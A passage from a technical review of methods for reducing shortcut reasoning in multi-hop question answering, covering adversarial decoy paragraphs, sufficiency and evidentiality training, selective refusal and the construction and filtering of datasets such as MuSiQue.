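The method is also hard to apply to questions that one paragraph answers completely, such as "Who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut?" The paragraph on *The Babadook* includes the director, the producers and the fact that it was her debut. A decoy naming other producers for Kent's debut would contradict the original answer, and one about another director's film would not match the question.

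A harder problem is that a model can improve on decoys without connecting any facts, as Min and colleagues showed with their single-paragraph BERT. For each question, they retrieved 50 Wikipedia paragraphs and used as distractors the eight that the model scored as most likely to contain the answer. The model's F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84. After they retrained it on contexts built the same way, its F1 on the new distractors rose to 60.10. When they limited the distractors to paragraphs about the same type of entity as the supporting ones, the original model's F1 fell further, to 40.73, but retraining raised it to 58.42.

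The retrained model still read one paragraph at a time, so it must have learned better one-hop cues. Its score on the original distractors fell eight points, to 59.12. That drop is much larger than any in AddDoc's results, though Min and colleagues replaced the original distractors in training instead of mixing the two kinds.

Their distractors were real paragraphs, while AddDoc's are altered copies, which may be easier to recognize. Valencia Street Circuit is a motor racing track, and Delhi is not in the state of Maharashtra, where the decoy places it. A model that has learned such facts could reject the decoy without using the paragraph about Sachin Warrier. The models in Jiang and Bansal's tests started from simple word vectors and had probably learned few such facts, but larger language models have learned many. AddDoc also leaves some one-hop cues that stronger models can use. Trivedi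 and colleagues found that XLNet could still reach a DiRe score of 47 F1 on the altered data for answers and supporting sentences together, compared with 36 under their own fix.

### Decoy sentences aimed at one hop

In *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021) returned to single decoy sentences but targeted each at a particular hop. They argued that replacing entities, as AddDoc does, leaves the decoy too weakly connected to the question, so their method keeps the entities and changes the relations between them.

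For example, one question is what government position was held by the woman who portrayed Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*. The answer is Chief of Protocol, a post that Shirley Temple held. The decoy keeps the character, the film and a government position, but replaces the woman who portrayed Archer with a man who voiced her and was Director of Diplomacy. This changes only the first hop, so a model that just looks for a government position now finds two.

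Ding and colleagues build such sentences automatically. They extract the entities and relations from the relevant paragraphs and look for the shortest path from an entity in the question to the answer. A BERT model trained on hand-labeled questions uses this path to assign the question's words to hops. The program then replaces common nouns, verbs and adjectives within one hop, with antonyms where possible and similar words otherwise. It adds a fake answer, turns the question into a statement and inserts the statement at a random place in every paragraph.

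They tested Yang and colleagues' baseline and two models that organize the text as a graph. DFGN links the entities mentioned in the paragraphs, and SAE, the strongest of the three, links sentences. With the decoys present, the baseline's EM fell from 42.5 to 29.9, DFGN's from 55.9 to 25.6 and SAE's from 67.7 to 43.0.

The evidence for altering only one hop is stronger than the evidence for altering relations rather than entities. On questions that follow a chain through a bridge entity, DFGN scored 16.4 when the decoy altered the first hop, 17.1 when it altered the second and 28.5 when it altered both, so decoys that left one hop intact were much more misleading. When Ding and colleagues changed entities instead of relations, DFGN's overall score rose only from 25.6 to 26.2, and the baseline's from 29.9 to 30.9.

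They retrained two of the models twice, once on decoy examples alone and once on the original training data plus a quarter of the decoy examples. In *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Augmentation Training*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the mixed training with a fifth of the decoy examples and added another model, SAE. The table gives exact match (EM) scores on both test sets.

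| Version | Model | Training data | Original test | Decoy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Baseline | Original only | 42.5 | 29.9 |
| 2021 | Baseline | Original plus 25% of decoy examples | 43.0 | 41.9 |
| 2021 | Baseline | Decoy examples only | 41.0 | 49.0 |
| 2021 | DFGN | Original only | 55.9 | 25.6 |
| 2021 | DFGN | Original plus 25% of decoy examples | 54.0 | 39.8 |
| 2021 | DFGN | Decoy examples only | 49.4 | 44.0 |
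| 2023 | Baseline | Original only | 42.5 | 29.9 |
| 2023 | Baseline | Original plus 20% of decoy examples | 43.2 | 41.9 |
| 2023 | DFGN | Original only | 54.2 | 23.6 |
| 2023 | DFGN | Original plus 20% of decoy examples | 54.9 | 40.1 |
| 2023 | SAE | Original only | 68.1 | 43.0 |
| 2023 | SAE | Original plus 20% of decoy examples | 65.9 | 53.0 |

The 2021 paper concludes that performance on regular data "can also be slightly improved or remain comparable". This fits the baseline trained on mixed data, but DFGN lost 1.9 points with mixed data and 6.5 with decoy examples alone. In the 2023 version, DFGN gained 0.7 points with mixed data. The results differ mostly because DFGN trained without decoys scored 55.9 in the 2021 version and 54.2 in the 2023 version. If DFGN's score can vary this much without any decoys, neither result is strong evidence of whether mixed training lowers its score.

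SAE's loss of 2.2 points is harder to dismiss because its score with the original data differed by only 0.4 between the two versions. All three models learn to mark supporting sentences, so this supervision does not always prevent a loss on the original test.

The baseline trained only on decoy examples scored higher with decoys (49.0) than without them (41.0), although a decoy contains nothing that should help a reader. Some regularity in the decoys probably revealed answers, and comparison questions are a likely source. When a question asks which of two things came first, for example, the decoy always names the wrong one, so a model can learn to choose the other. In yes-or-no questions, the wording of the decoy also depends on the correct answer. On questions with two named options, DFGN showed little sign of using this cue after mixed training, scoring 56.4 with decoys and 56.7 without.

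The same sentence appears in all ten paragraphs, so a model could also learn to avoid any answer that is repeated. Ding and colleagues tested whether the training helped DFGN against two older kinds of decoy on bridge questions. With Jia and Liang's sentences, which appear once, at the end of the context, its EM rose from 20.1 to 35.3, so it must have learned more than to avoid repeated answers. With AddDoc's paragraphs, EM rose only from 38.9 to 43.0.

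The smaller gain makes sense because a careful reader can reject the Director of Diplomacy sentence without using a second paragraph. The sentence describes a man who voiced Corliss Archer, while the question asks about the woman who portrayed her. An AddDoc decoy matches every detail the question gives about the paragraph containing the answer. Unless the decoy's odd details show that it is fake, a reader can reject it only by following the link from the other supporting paragraph.

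## Training on contexts with missing evidence

Researchers can remove evidence from the context instead of adding decoys, and train the model to detect when evidence is missing. Suppose a question asks where Sachin Warrier's employer has its headquarters, and researchers delete the paragraph about Warrier. A model that finds the answer, Mumbai, by searching for the word "headquarters" will still find it. A model that first identifies Warrier's employer and then finds its headquarters can no longer complete the first step, so it should treat the context as incomplete.

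Trivedi and colleagues used this idea to change a whole dataset automatically, and labeled each context to show the model whether anything is missing. In *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021) instead trained a model to be less confident in its answer when the evidence is incomplete.

### The sufficiency transformation

In the Cold War example, the year 1947 links the two supporting facts. If the fact about the start of the war is missing, a model that never connects the two still answers "India". When it also has to identify two supporting facts, it replaces the missing one with the next best match, a sentence about a war that began in 1950. The years no longer match, but the model doesn't compare them because it handles each fact separately.

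The contrastive support sufficiency transformation of Trivedi and colleagues turns each HotpotQA question into three examples with different contexts:

- The first context lacks one supporting paragraph and has the label "insufficient".
- The second lacks the other supporting paragraph and has the same label.
- The third has both supporting paragraphs but lacks one randomly chosen distractor. Its label is "sufficient".

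Removing a distractor from the third context leaves nine paragraphs in each context, so a model can't tell them apart by length. Only the sufficient context comes with a correct answer and supporting facts to learn from. There are twice as many insufficient contexts as sufficient ones, so the researchers dropped half of the insufficient ones during training to balance the labels.

For each question, the model gets its usual score, such as F1, for its answer in the sufficient context only if it labels all three contexts correctly. Otherwise it scores zero. A model that calls every context sufficient therefore scores zero, however good its answers are. One that picks each label by tossing a coin gets all three right one time in eight.

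The method also works for longer chains. A question with n supporting facts becomes 2ⁿ − 1 examples, one with all the facts and one for every way of removing some but not all of them. That makes seven examples for three facts and fifteen for four. Again, the program removes distractors until all the contexts are equally long.

### What disconnected reasoning can still score

A model can pass this test without connecting any facts, by looking for each supporting paragraph separately and calling the context sufficient if it finds two. This is a realistic possibility because XLNet was very good at finding HotpotQA's supporting paragraphs even when half of the evidence was missing.

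Trivedi and colleagues therefore extended their DiRe probe to cover the new labels. They trained XLNet on contexts with one supporting paragraph or none, and checked whether it could tell the two cases apart. A model that can do this for each paragraph separately has enough information to work out the sufficiency labels without connecting the paragraphs. On the probe, XLNet's answer score was 40.7 F1 for the transformed dataset, compared with 59.8 for the original. The other scores, which also cover supporting paragraphs or sentences, fell by 12 to 26 points.

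The remaining 40.7 points are still a large share of the possible score. The version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time gets its points by counting the paragraphs that look like supporting ones and classifying the context as sufficient if there is more than one. Its F1 fell from 67.4 on the original questions to 44.1 on the transformed ones. The transformation lowers the score a model can get through disconnected reasoning, but a model trained on the transformed questions can still do fairly well by getting better at recognizing supporting paragraphs.

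The earlier comparison with AddDoc, in which XLNet scored 47 F1 on data with decoys and 36 on the transformed data, probably overstates the transformation's advantage. XLNet had to find the answer and the supporting sentences on both datasets, but on the transformed data it also lost all credit for a question if it got the extra labels wrong. On data with both decoys and the transformation, XLNet scored 33, three points less than on the transformed data without decoys. This comparison is fairer because both scores depend on the extra labels.

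### Why the lower scores are not an original-set cost

Ordinary models also do worse on the transformed data. When Trivedi and colleagues trained and tested XLNet on transformed questions, its EM was about 18 points lower than when they used the original questions for both. The two scores come from different tests, so the gap doesn't measure how training on transformed data affects performance on the original test set. Neither the paper nor its appendices give an original-set score for a model trained on transformed data, so that effect is unknown.

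The DiRe scores have a similar limit. They show that the transformed dataset is a better test because it gives less credit for disconnected reasoning, but they don't show that training on it would make a model connect more facts on ordinary HotpotQA questions.

The researchers checked whether scores on the transformed test were lower simply because scoring depends on three examples at once. They made three copies of each question, removed a random distractor from each copy and required the right output on all three. Scores hardly changed, so grouping alone does not explain the drop.

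Another possibility is that some labels are wrong because a distractor contains the same information as the missing paragraph. Crowd workers found two such cases in 115 (1.7%), and the researchers estimated from this that a person would lose about 6 points of EM, a third of XLNet's drop. But the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. By the same calculation, a person would then lose about 18 points, about as many as XLNet did.

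The labels also depend on what counts as sufficient. Many bridge questions need only one hop or, like the one about the founder of Kaiser Ventures, include a condition that a reader can ignore. The transformation labels their context insufficient if either supporting paragraph is missing, even if the other one gives the answer. Trivedi and colleagues' crowd workers seem to have agreed with this stricter standard. They accepted only two of the pairs that combined one supporting paragraph with one distractor, and would have accepted many more if a single paragraph had seemed enough. But the 115 questions are only those on which the workers agreed, which may have excluded the doubtful cases.

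Under the stricter standard, a model has to confirm every detail in the question before labeling the context sufficient. The original test gives full credit for the founder's name whether or not the model has confirmed that he was the father of modern American shipbuilding. Training on the labels could therefore teach a model to check details when the original test gives no credit for doing so, although this would not necessarily lower its score there. XLNet outputs the sufficiency label separately from the answer, so one could ignore the label on the original test.

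### Examples with an answer but no evidence

Lee and colleagues use "evidentiality" to mean whether the context supports the model's answer. They call their labels pseudo-evidentiality because a program and the model itself generate them, instead of human annotators. The method uses information about which two of the ten paragraphs are supporting, but not HotpotQA's labels for supporting sentences.

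The model is based on RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. It predicts where the answer starts and ends, and whether the answer is a piece of text, "yes", "no" or missing from the context. Each basic training example consists of either the two supporting paragraphs, which contain the answer, or two distractor paragraphs, which do not.

These examples can teach a model to recognize when there is no answer, but not when an answer has no support. For that, the researchers added evidence-negative examples, which contain the right answer without all the evidence for it. There are three kinds, shown here with the question about Kasper Schmeichel's father:

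- The answer sentence alone. The context is just the sentence that reports the 1992 IFFHS vote.
- The answer sentence with irrelevant text. The same sentence appears together with distractor paragraphs.
- Partial evidence with irrelevant text. The context has Peter Schmeichel's paragraph and a distractor, but not the paragraph that identifies Peter as Kasper's father.

A model that confidently answers "World's Best Goalkeeper" in any of these contexts has not used the text to connect Kasper with Peter. As with the sufficiency labels, some of these examples will contain enough information to answer the question.

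### Finding the evidence by inserting and erasing sentences

The model also needs evidence-positive examples, which contain the answer and everything that supports it, ideally without much else. Lee and colleagues had no sentence labels, so they inferred which sentences matter from the model's behavior. They start with the sentence that contains the answer and add others one at a time. An earlier method chose whichever sentence most increased the model's confidence in the right answer. Lee and colleagues also consider how much confidence falls when they erase sentences from the full text.

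Let D be the text of the two supporting paragraphs, E the sentences chosen so far, and P(text) the probability that the model gives to the right answer when it reads that text. The score of a candidate sentence S is

[P(E with S) − P(E)] + [P(D) − P(D without E and S)]

The first bracketed term is the gain from inserting the sentence, and the second is the loss from erasing it along with the sentences already chosen. At each step the program adds the sentence with the highest score. It stops when the best score is negative or after five steps, which should be enough because 99% of HotpotQA questions need fewer than six sentences of evidence.

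On the training data, this method selected an average of 3.64 sentences per question, compared with 2.38 in the human labels. It found 86.6% of the human-labeled sentences, and 61.1% of the sentences it selected were human-labeled. Measured against the human labels, F1 was 69.35 when the score used both insertion and erasure, and 54.05 when it used insertion alone.

The method is partly circular because it identifies evidence by its effect on the model's answer, and a model that uses shortcuts may skip some of that evidence. If erasing the sentence about Kasper's father has no effect on the answer, the program is unlikely to choose it. The results are consistent with this concern: the same procedure found only 63.7% of the labeled sentences when run on a model trained on single paragraphs, compared with 86.6% for the full model. The researchers therefore train for three epochs (passes through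 the data) without evidence-positive examples, extract the evidence, and then train for three more epochs with it.

### Lowering confidence without a biased predictor

For examples with an answer and full support, Lee and colleagues use an ordinary loss, which is small when the model gives a high probability to the right output:

L(answer) = −log P(start) − log P(end) − log P(type)

Here P(start) and P(end) are the probabilities of the correct start and end positions, and P(type) is the probability of the correct answer type. On evidence-negative examples, the aim is the opposite, to keep the model from being confident. A simple way to do this is to penalize any preference for one answer over another:

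R(uniform) = KL(P ‖ U)

P is the model's distribution over possible answers, and U is the uniform distribution, which gives every position in the text the same probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P is from U. It is zero if they are identical, so training with this penalty spreads the model's probability evenly over the text.

The penalty may also affect well-supported answers. The sentence about the 1992 vote appears in both the evidence-negative contexts and the complete context. If the model learns not to rely on that sentence when it appears alone, it may also rely on it less when Kasper's paragraph is present. Similar penalties had lowered confidence on unbiased examples in other language tasks.

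### Adding a deliberately biased predictor

To avoid this, Lee and colleagues add a second predictor that reads the same internal representation of the text as the main one. They train it to answer evidence-negative examples correctly, so that it learns the shortcuts, and then push the main predictor away from it. With B for the biased predictor's distribution, the loss on an evidence-negative example is

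R(biased) = CE(B, A) − λ · KL(B ‖ P)

CE(B, A) is the cross-entropy, which is low when the biased predictor gives the right answer A a high probability. The second term has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the main predictor's distribution P moves away from B. The researchers hold B fixed in this term so that it updates only the main predictor. The weight λ sets the term's strength, and 0.01 worked better than 0.1 or 1.

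Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and the biased predictor gives the right one a probability of 0.9. If the main predictor also gives it 0.9, the divergence is zero. If the main predictor gives it 0.3, the divergence is about 0.79, which lowers the loss by about 0.008 when λ is 0.01. The divergence term therefore has only a small effect on the loss for any one example, and it applies only where evidence is missing.

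The total loss adds up the parts:

L(total) = Σ L(answer) over the basic examples + Σ R(biased) over the evidence-negative examples + u · Σ L(answer) over the evidence-positive examples

The factor u is 0 for the first three epochs and 1 afterwards.

The biased predictor is meant to isolate what the model can do with a shortcut, so that training the model away from it doesn't affect how the model uses real evidence. The evidence for this is mixed. The researchers compared the models' confidence in the right answer when given all the human-labeled evidence and when given only the answer sentence. The uniform penalty lowered confidence with only the answer sentence but left it about the same with the full evidence, so the feared harm to the use of real evidence did not clearly appear. The biased predictor did better, lowering confidence with only the answer sentence and raising it with the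 full evidence.

### Results on the original and challenge sets

Lee and colleagues compare their model with a baseline that follows Min and colleagues' design and is trained on one paragraph at a time. They test the models on three kinds of input: single paragraphs, pairs of paragraphs, and five sentences picked from all ten paragraphs by a separate model trained on the pseudo-evidence. When given pairs, a model answers from the pair most likely to contain an answer. They also add their training to a stronger system that retrieves evidence by following a graph of Wikipedia articles.

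The original set is HotpotQA's development set of 7,405 questions. The challenge set is the 1,653 of those questions on which the single-paragraph baseline had an F1 of zero. All scores are F1.

| Model | Text at test time | Original set | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Single paragraphs | 68.65 | 0.0 |
| Baseline | Pairs of paragraphs | 62.01 | 30.07 |
| Lee and colleagues | Single paragraphs | 32.61 | 19.81 |
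| Lee and colleagues | Pairs of paragraphs | 68.08 | 41.69 |
| Lee and colleagues | Selected sentences | 70.21 | 44.57 |
| Graph-based system | Retrieved evidence | 73.30 | 48.54 |
| Graph-based system with their training | Retrieved evidence | 73.95 | 50.15 |

The baseline scores zero on the challenge set by construction, because the researchers removed every question on which it scored anything. Some of the remaining questions probably need two hops, but others may have a shortcut that the baseline missed. The researchers' own model scored 19.81 on the same questions while reading one paragraph at a time, so the challenge set still contains shortcuts.

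The selection also affects the comparison on pairs, where the baseline scored 30.07 and the new model 41.69. The baseline's own failures defined the set, so a different model would probably do better on those questions even if it reasoned no better. The baseline had also been trained only on single paragraphs, so pairs were a new kind of input for it.

The drop from 68.65 to 32.61 on single paragraphs is clearer evidence that the training had the intended effect, since the new model was much less likely to answer correctly from one paragraph. Given pairs of paragraphs, it scored 68.08, about half a point below the baseline's best score, and given selected sentences, it scored 1.56 points above that. The training therefore reduced performance on the original test only slightly, if at all.

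### What the separate parts contributed

The ablations, in which Lee and colleagues remove parts of the training, give a better estimate of the effect because all versions belong to the same model family. The last column below shows the score on the 5,752 original questions outside the challenge set, which can be calculated from the ablation results by subtracting the challenge questions' share from the overall average.

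| Training | Original set | Challenge set | Other original questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.21 | 44.57 | 77.6 |
| Uniform penalty instead of biased predictor | 69.64 | 42.54 | 77.4 |
| No evidence-positive examples | 68.51 | 40.78 | 76.5 |
| No evidence-positive or evidence-negative examples | 66.42 | 40.75 | 73.8 |

The full method scored 3.8 points higher on both the challenge set and the other questions than the version that had neither kind of evidence example. It did not lower scores on the original set, but there is also no sign that it helps more on questions that the single-paragraph baseline failed. The gain looks more like a general improvement in reading than a specific fix for shortcuts.

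Adding only the evidence-negative examples, which were meant to discourage shortcuts, raised the score by just 0.03 points on the challenge set, compared with 2.7 on the other questions. Nearly all of the improvement on the challenge set came after the evidence-positive examples were added too. These are short collections of relevant sentences, much like the selected sentences the model reads at test time, so part of their benefit may come from practice with that format. The paper does not test evidence-positive examples alone, which would help separate the two effects.

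Replacing the uniform penalty with the biased predictor added 2.0 points on the challenge set and 0.2 on the other questions. One would expect this pattern if the biased predictor made training more selective. However, the paper gives only one result per version, and a two-point difference on 1,653 questions could partly be chance.

Jiang and Bansal's largest loss on the original data was about two points, Trivedi and colleagues did not measure one, and Lee and colleagues' ablations show a gain. These results do not fit the later claim in *Counterfactual Multihop QA* (Guo, Gong and Lai, 2022) that performance on the original data "drops significantly" when existing methods reduce disconnected reasoning. The paper cites AddDoc, the sufficiency transformation and pseudo-evidentiality training, but it does not rerun any of them or give figures for the drop.

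### When the model can refuse to answer

A drop in standard test performance is easier to see when a model can refuse to answer because evidence is missing. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (Sato, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on 2,400 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Each question came with four contexts: one with little or no relevant evidence, one with some of it, one with just enough, and one with enough plus extra text. The model learned to refuse with the first two and answer with the last two.

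Part of their loss deals directly with the step from partial to sufficient evidence. For each context, they subtract the log-probability of a refusal from the log-probability of the start of the right answer. The difference should be clearly negative with partial evidence and clearly positive with just enough evidence. Another term penalizes the model if adding extra text then shrinks the difference.

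Adding contexts with missing evidence to the training data, instead of training the same model only on sufficient contexts, reduced the share of unsupported answers from 77.8% to 9.5% on separate test contexts with missing evidence. On ordinary answerable questions, F1 fell from 66.0 to 58.4 and EM from 54.6 to 45.9. The sufficiency transformation lacks this kind of comparison, although these results come from one small model and a single training run.

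Unnecessary refusals can account for the whole drop in F1. The model refused 23.4% of the answerable questions. If each refusal scores zero, the model averaged about 76 F1 on the questions it answered, and it would have matched ordinary training by averaging only 32 on the ones it refused. Another explanation is that both models trained for the same number of steps, so this one may have had less training on answers because some of its steps went to refusals. A simpler method that also taught the model to refuse had almost the same result, with an F1 of 59.0 and 23.6% unnecessary refusals.

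Sato and colleagues make the model choose between an answer and a refusal, and refusals earn no credit on the original test. The two earlier methods don't have to lose points this way, because their models can still give their best answer when they predict that evidence is missing. Trivedi and colleagues' XLNet gives its sufficiency label separately from its answer, and Lee and colleagues use their model's estimate that an answer is missing to choose between pairs of paragraphs.

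The number of unnecessary refusals also depends on how training scores them. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and training favors those that earn a higher reward. A right answer, or a refusal when evidence is missing, earns a positive reward. An unnecessary refusal earns zero, and a wrong answer earns a negative reward. The reward sizes depend on how often the model was right and wrong before training, so a model that initially made many mistakes gets a larger reward for being right. A separate check reduces the credit for reasoning steps that do not use the required evidence.

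Llama-3.1-8B was trained on MuSiQue questions with and without sufficient evidence, then tested on a mix of ordinary HotpotQA questions and versions with one supporting document missing. Correct responses rose from 63.7% to 85.5%, and wrong ones fell from 33.9% to 11.4%. The rest were unnecessary refusals, which rose only slightly, from 2.4% to 3.1%. On MuSiQue, unnecessary refusals made up 11.2% of responses, slightly less than before training. A model can therefore learn to refuse when evidence is missing without refusing many more answerable questions. Correct responses include justified refusals, so these figures do not show whether the model's answers to the original HotpotQA questions improved.

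## Filtering and rebalancing the questions

Some HotpotQA questions, like the one about the founder of Kaiser Ventures, need only one hop regardless of the context, so adding decoys or removing paragraphs can't fix them. Researchers can instead remove these questions, or add enough questions without a shortcut to outweigh them.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), who also designed the DiRe probe, used filtering to build a new dataset, *MuSiQue*. They composed multi-hop questions from single-hop ones so that they could test each link between two hops before anyone wrote the full question.

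### Testing the link between two hops

Suppose a model answers each hop correctly with probability p when it has the earlier answers, and answers the last hop correctly with probability r when it doesn't. It gets a k-hop question right with probability pᵏ if it works through every hop, and with probability r if it skips to the last one, however long the chain is. If p is 0.8 and r is 0.5, the model gets a four-hop question right about 41% of the time by working through every hop and 50% of the time by skipping. The researchers therefore wanted questions for which r is lower than pᵏ.

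MuSiQue builds multi-hop questions from single-hop questions in five datasets based on Wikipedia, including SQuAD. A program looks for pairs in which the answer to one question is a named entity that appears in the other. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) combine into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

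Trivedi and colleagues call the question about the first president the "head" and the question that depends on its answer the "tail". They tested both with Longformer, a language model for long texts. For each question, they collected predictions from two models that had not been trained on it.

- **Head.** The model sees the question without any context. The researchers kept the question if the average F1 of the two answers was below 0.5. Above that, a model may already know the answer and not need the paragraph.
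- **Tail.** The program masks the earlier answer, leaving only "Who succeeded ...?", and supplies the supporting paragraph with nine distractors. The researchers kept the question if the average answer F1 was at most 0.25. They also kept it if the answer F1 was at most 0.75 and the models did not identify the supporting paragraph perfectly.

A pair stayed only if both questions passed. For example, a HotpotQA question that asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* would fail. Only one person in its context is known for a satirical novel, so a model can find the book without learning that the author is Kurt Vonnegut.

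The program chained the surviving pairs into questions of two to four hops. One four-hop question asks when Napoleon occupied a certain city. To identify the city, a reader must work out who introduced the Louis XVI style at court, who her mother was and where the mother died. Crowd workers checked that the links referred to the same entities, rejected about 8% of the cases, and wrote the final questions. The finished dataset has 24,814 questions, of which 19,938 are for training.

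### The split, the distractors and the unanswerable twins

A single-hop question can appear in up to 100 multi-hop questions. A random split would put many single-hop questions in both the training and test sets, and a model could then recall an answer instead of working it out. Trivedi and colleagues counted two multi-hop questions as overlapping if they shared a single-hop question, an answer to a single-hop question, or a supporting paragraph. They chose a training set that overlapped as little as possible with the remaining questions, then deleted every remaining question that still overlapped with it.

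Each context has 20 paragraphs. The program finds distractors by searching with the text of the single-hop questions, leaving out the intermediate answers. It searches only paragraphs that support other single-hop questions in the collection, because a model might recognize supporting paragraphs by their general character if the distractors came from all of Wikipedia.

A second version of the dataset, MuSiQue-Full, adds an unanswerable version of every question. The program picks one of the single-hop questions at random and builds a context that does not contain its answer. This is stricter than the earlier sufficiency transformation, which removes an annotated supporting paragraph but may leave the same fact in a distractor. One of the researchers checked 50 examples by hand and agreed with the label in 45.

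A model gets credit for its answer only if it correctly labels both contexts in a pair as answerable or unanswerable. With this scoring, a model that reads one paragraph fell from 35.7 F1 to 2.3 on the test set, while the best model that can combine paragraphs fell from 52.3 to 34.8. Part of each drop comes from the stricter scoring. But random guessing would label both contexts correctly a quarter of the time, which would have left the single-paragraph model with about 9 F1. It scored lower than that, probably because it gave both contexts the same label in most pairs.

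### What each step contributed

To measure the effect of the filter and the careful split, Trivedi and colleagues built versions of the dataset without them, keeping the training sets the same size. The table gives answer F1 for three models.

| Version of MuSiQue | One paragraph | Context without the question | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 32.0 | 3.4 | 42.3 |
| Without the filter | 59.2 | 8.6 | 60.6 |
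| With a random split | 85.1 | 69.5 | 87.3 |

On the complete dataset, the model that reads the full context scores 10.3 points higher than the one that reads a single paragraph. The difference is only 1.4 points without the filter and 2.2 with a random split, so the filter and the non-random split both make it more useful to read several paragraphs. With a random split, a model that never sees the question still scores 69.5, presumably because it has learned which paragraphs and answers recur.

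The ablated sets used machine-written questions, at least where the filter was missing. Crowd workers had not written questions for the pairs the filter rejected, so the researchers trained BART, another language model, to write them. BART's questions may follow the wording of the single-hop questions more closely than human-written ones would, making the supporting text easier to match. The filter's exact effect is therefore uncertain, although the single-paragraph model's 27-point rise seems too large for wording alone to explain.

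The researchers also varied the distractors in the complete dataset:

| Context | One paragraph | Full context |
|---|---|---|
| 10 paragraphs, distractors from all of Wikipedia | 42.5 | 57.2 |
| 10 paragraphs, distractors from other questions' supporting paragraphs | 28.0 | 54.1 |
| 20 paragraphs, distractors from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| 20 paragraphs, distractors from other questions' supporting paragraphs | 32.0 | 42.3 |

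The source of the distractors matters. A model that did not see the question could identify the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4 when it was given 20 paragraphs, with distractors drawn from all of Wikipedia. It scored zero when the distractors came from other questions' supporting paragraphs.

The evidence for longer contexts is weaker. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that using 20 paragraphs instead of 10 makes the dataset harder and less open to shortcuts. But with the distractors they chose, the longer context raised the single-paragraph score by four points and lowered the full-context score by almost twelve. Some of the added difficulty seems to come from reading a long text.

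### MuSiQue compared with older datasets

For a fair comparison, the researchers trained on about 20,000 questions from each dataset. The scores are answer F1.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Single-paragraph model | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| DiRe score | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

The DiRe score on HotpotQA is higher here than the earlier 59.8, which came from a different model, XLNet-Base. The DiRe score is about 40 points below human performance on MuSiQue, 16 points below on HotpotQA, and 20 points below on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so a model has much more room to improve on MuSiQue by connecting facts.

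With normal training, the model used to measure the DiRe scores reached 47.3 on MuSiQue and 79.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Its DiRe score is about 80% of its normal score on both datasets. The filter lowered the score a model could get from disconnected reasoning, but the normal score fell by about the same proportion. This does not mean that models trained on MuSiQue get most of their score from disconnected reasoning.

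Results by number of hops also suggest that some models still skip steps. A model that breaks the question into parts and answers them in order scored 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop. Such a decline is expected if every hop can fail. The model that reads the full context and answers directly stayed at around 42 regardless of the number of hops, as expected if it goes straight to the last step.

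### The price in data

The filter kept 74.5% of the head questions but only 26.5% of the tail questions. It removed the other tail questions because they were too easy to answer without the link to the earlier hop. Trivedi and colleagues chose the thresholds after reading a sample of predictions, and describe them as a tradeoff between limiting cheating and keeping the dataset large. MuSiQue has about 20,000 training questions, compared with 90,000 in HotpotQA and 167,000 in 2WikiMultiHopQA.

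Even with these thresholds, about a fifth of the tails in the finished validation set could still be answered without the earlier hop. When the researchers applied the same tests to that set, using models trained on the finished training set, 79.0% of the tails and 87.7% of the heads passed.

MuSiQue has no equivalent to the drop in original-test-set scores measured for HotpotQA, because there was no earlier, unfiltered MuSiQue with its own test set. Models score low on MuSiQue because its questions are harder. Whether training on it helps or harms a model on older datasets is a separate question about transfer.

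### Filtering when the shortcut is unknown

The masking test depends on knowing where the hops are. Without this information, researchers need a filter that detects easy examples another way. The best-known one is AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), which first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a dataset of commonsense problems. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) explained the method and tested it more widely.

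Their main test case was SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. AFLite works in rounds:

1. A language model trained on a small sample of the data turns every other example into a list of numbers. The researchers then set the sample aside.
2. The program splits the examples at random 64 times. Each time, it trains a simple linear classifier on one part and tests it on the rest.
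3. Each example gets a predictability score, the share of its tests in which the classifier was right.
4. The program removes the most predictable examples, up to 10,000 per round, if their score is at least 0.75. It stops when too few examples reach that score or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

An example that appeared in the test part 58 times and was predicted correctly 55 of those times would score 0.95, so the program would probably remove it.

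Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI from 550,000 training examples to 182,000 and tested RoBERTa on HANS, which tests whether models rely on similar wording or sentence structure. Training on the filtered data instead of the full set raised accuracy on three kinds of misleading pairs from 88.4% to 94.1%, from 28.2% to 46.3%, and from 21.7% to 38.5%. A random sample of the same size gave 56.6%, 19.6% and 13.8%, so the choice of examples mattered. On two broader sets of tests, the filtered and full data gave results within three points of each other.

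Filtering also removes examples that are easy to answer correctly without a shortcut. One removed pair was "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand" and "A man smiles", where the first sentence plainly implies the second. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove such examples.

HotpotQA's own split has a similar problem. Yang and colleagues put the questions that their model answered confidently into a "medium" training set, but they counted about 93% of these as needing more than one hop. The questions stood out because 32% asked for something with several listed properties, like the former Pirate nicknamed "The Cobra", compared with 15% in the development set. The earlier criticism of that question suggests that some of the 93% had shortcuts, but the model's confident right answers do not show which ones did.

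### How far balancing can go

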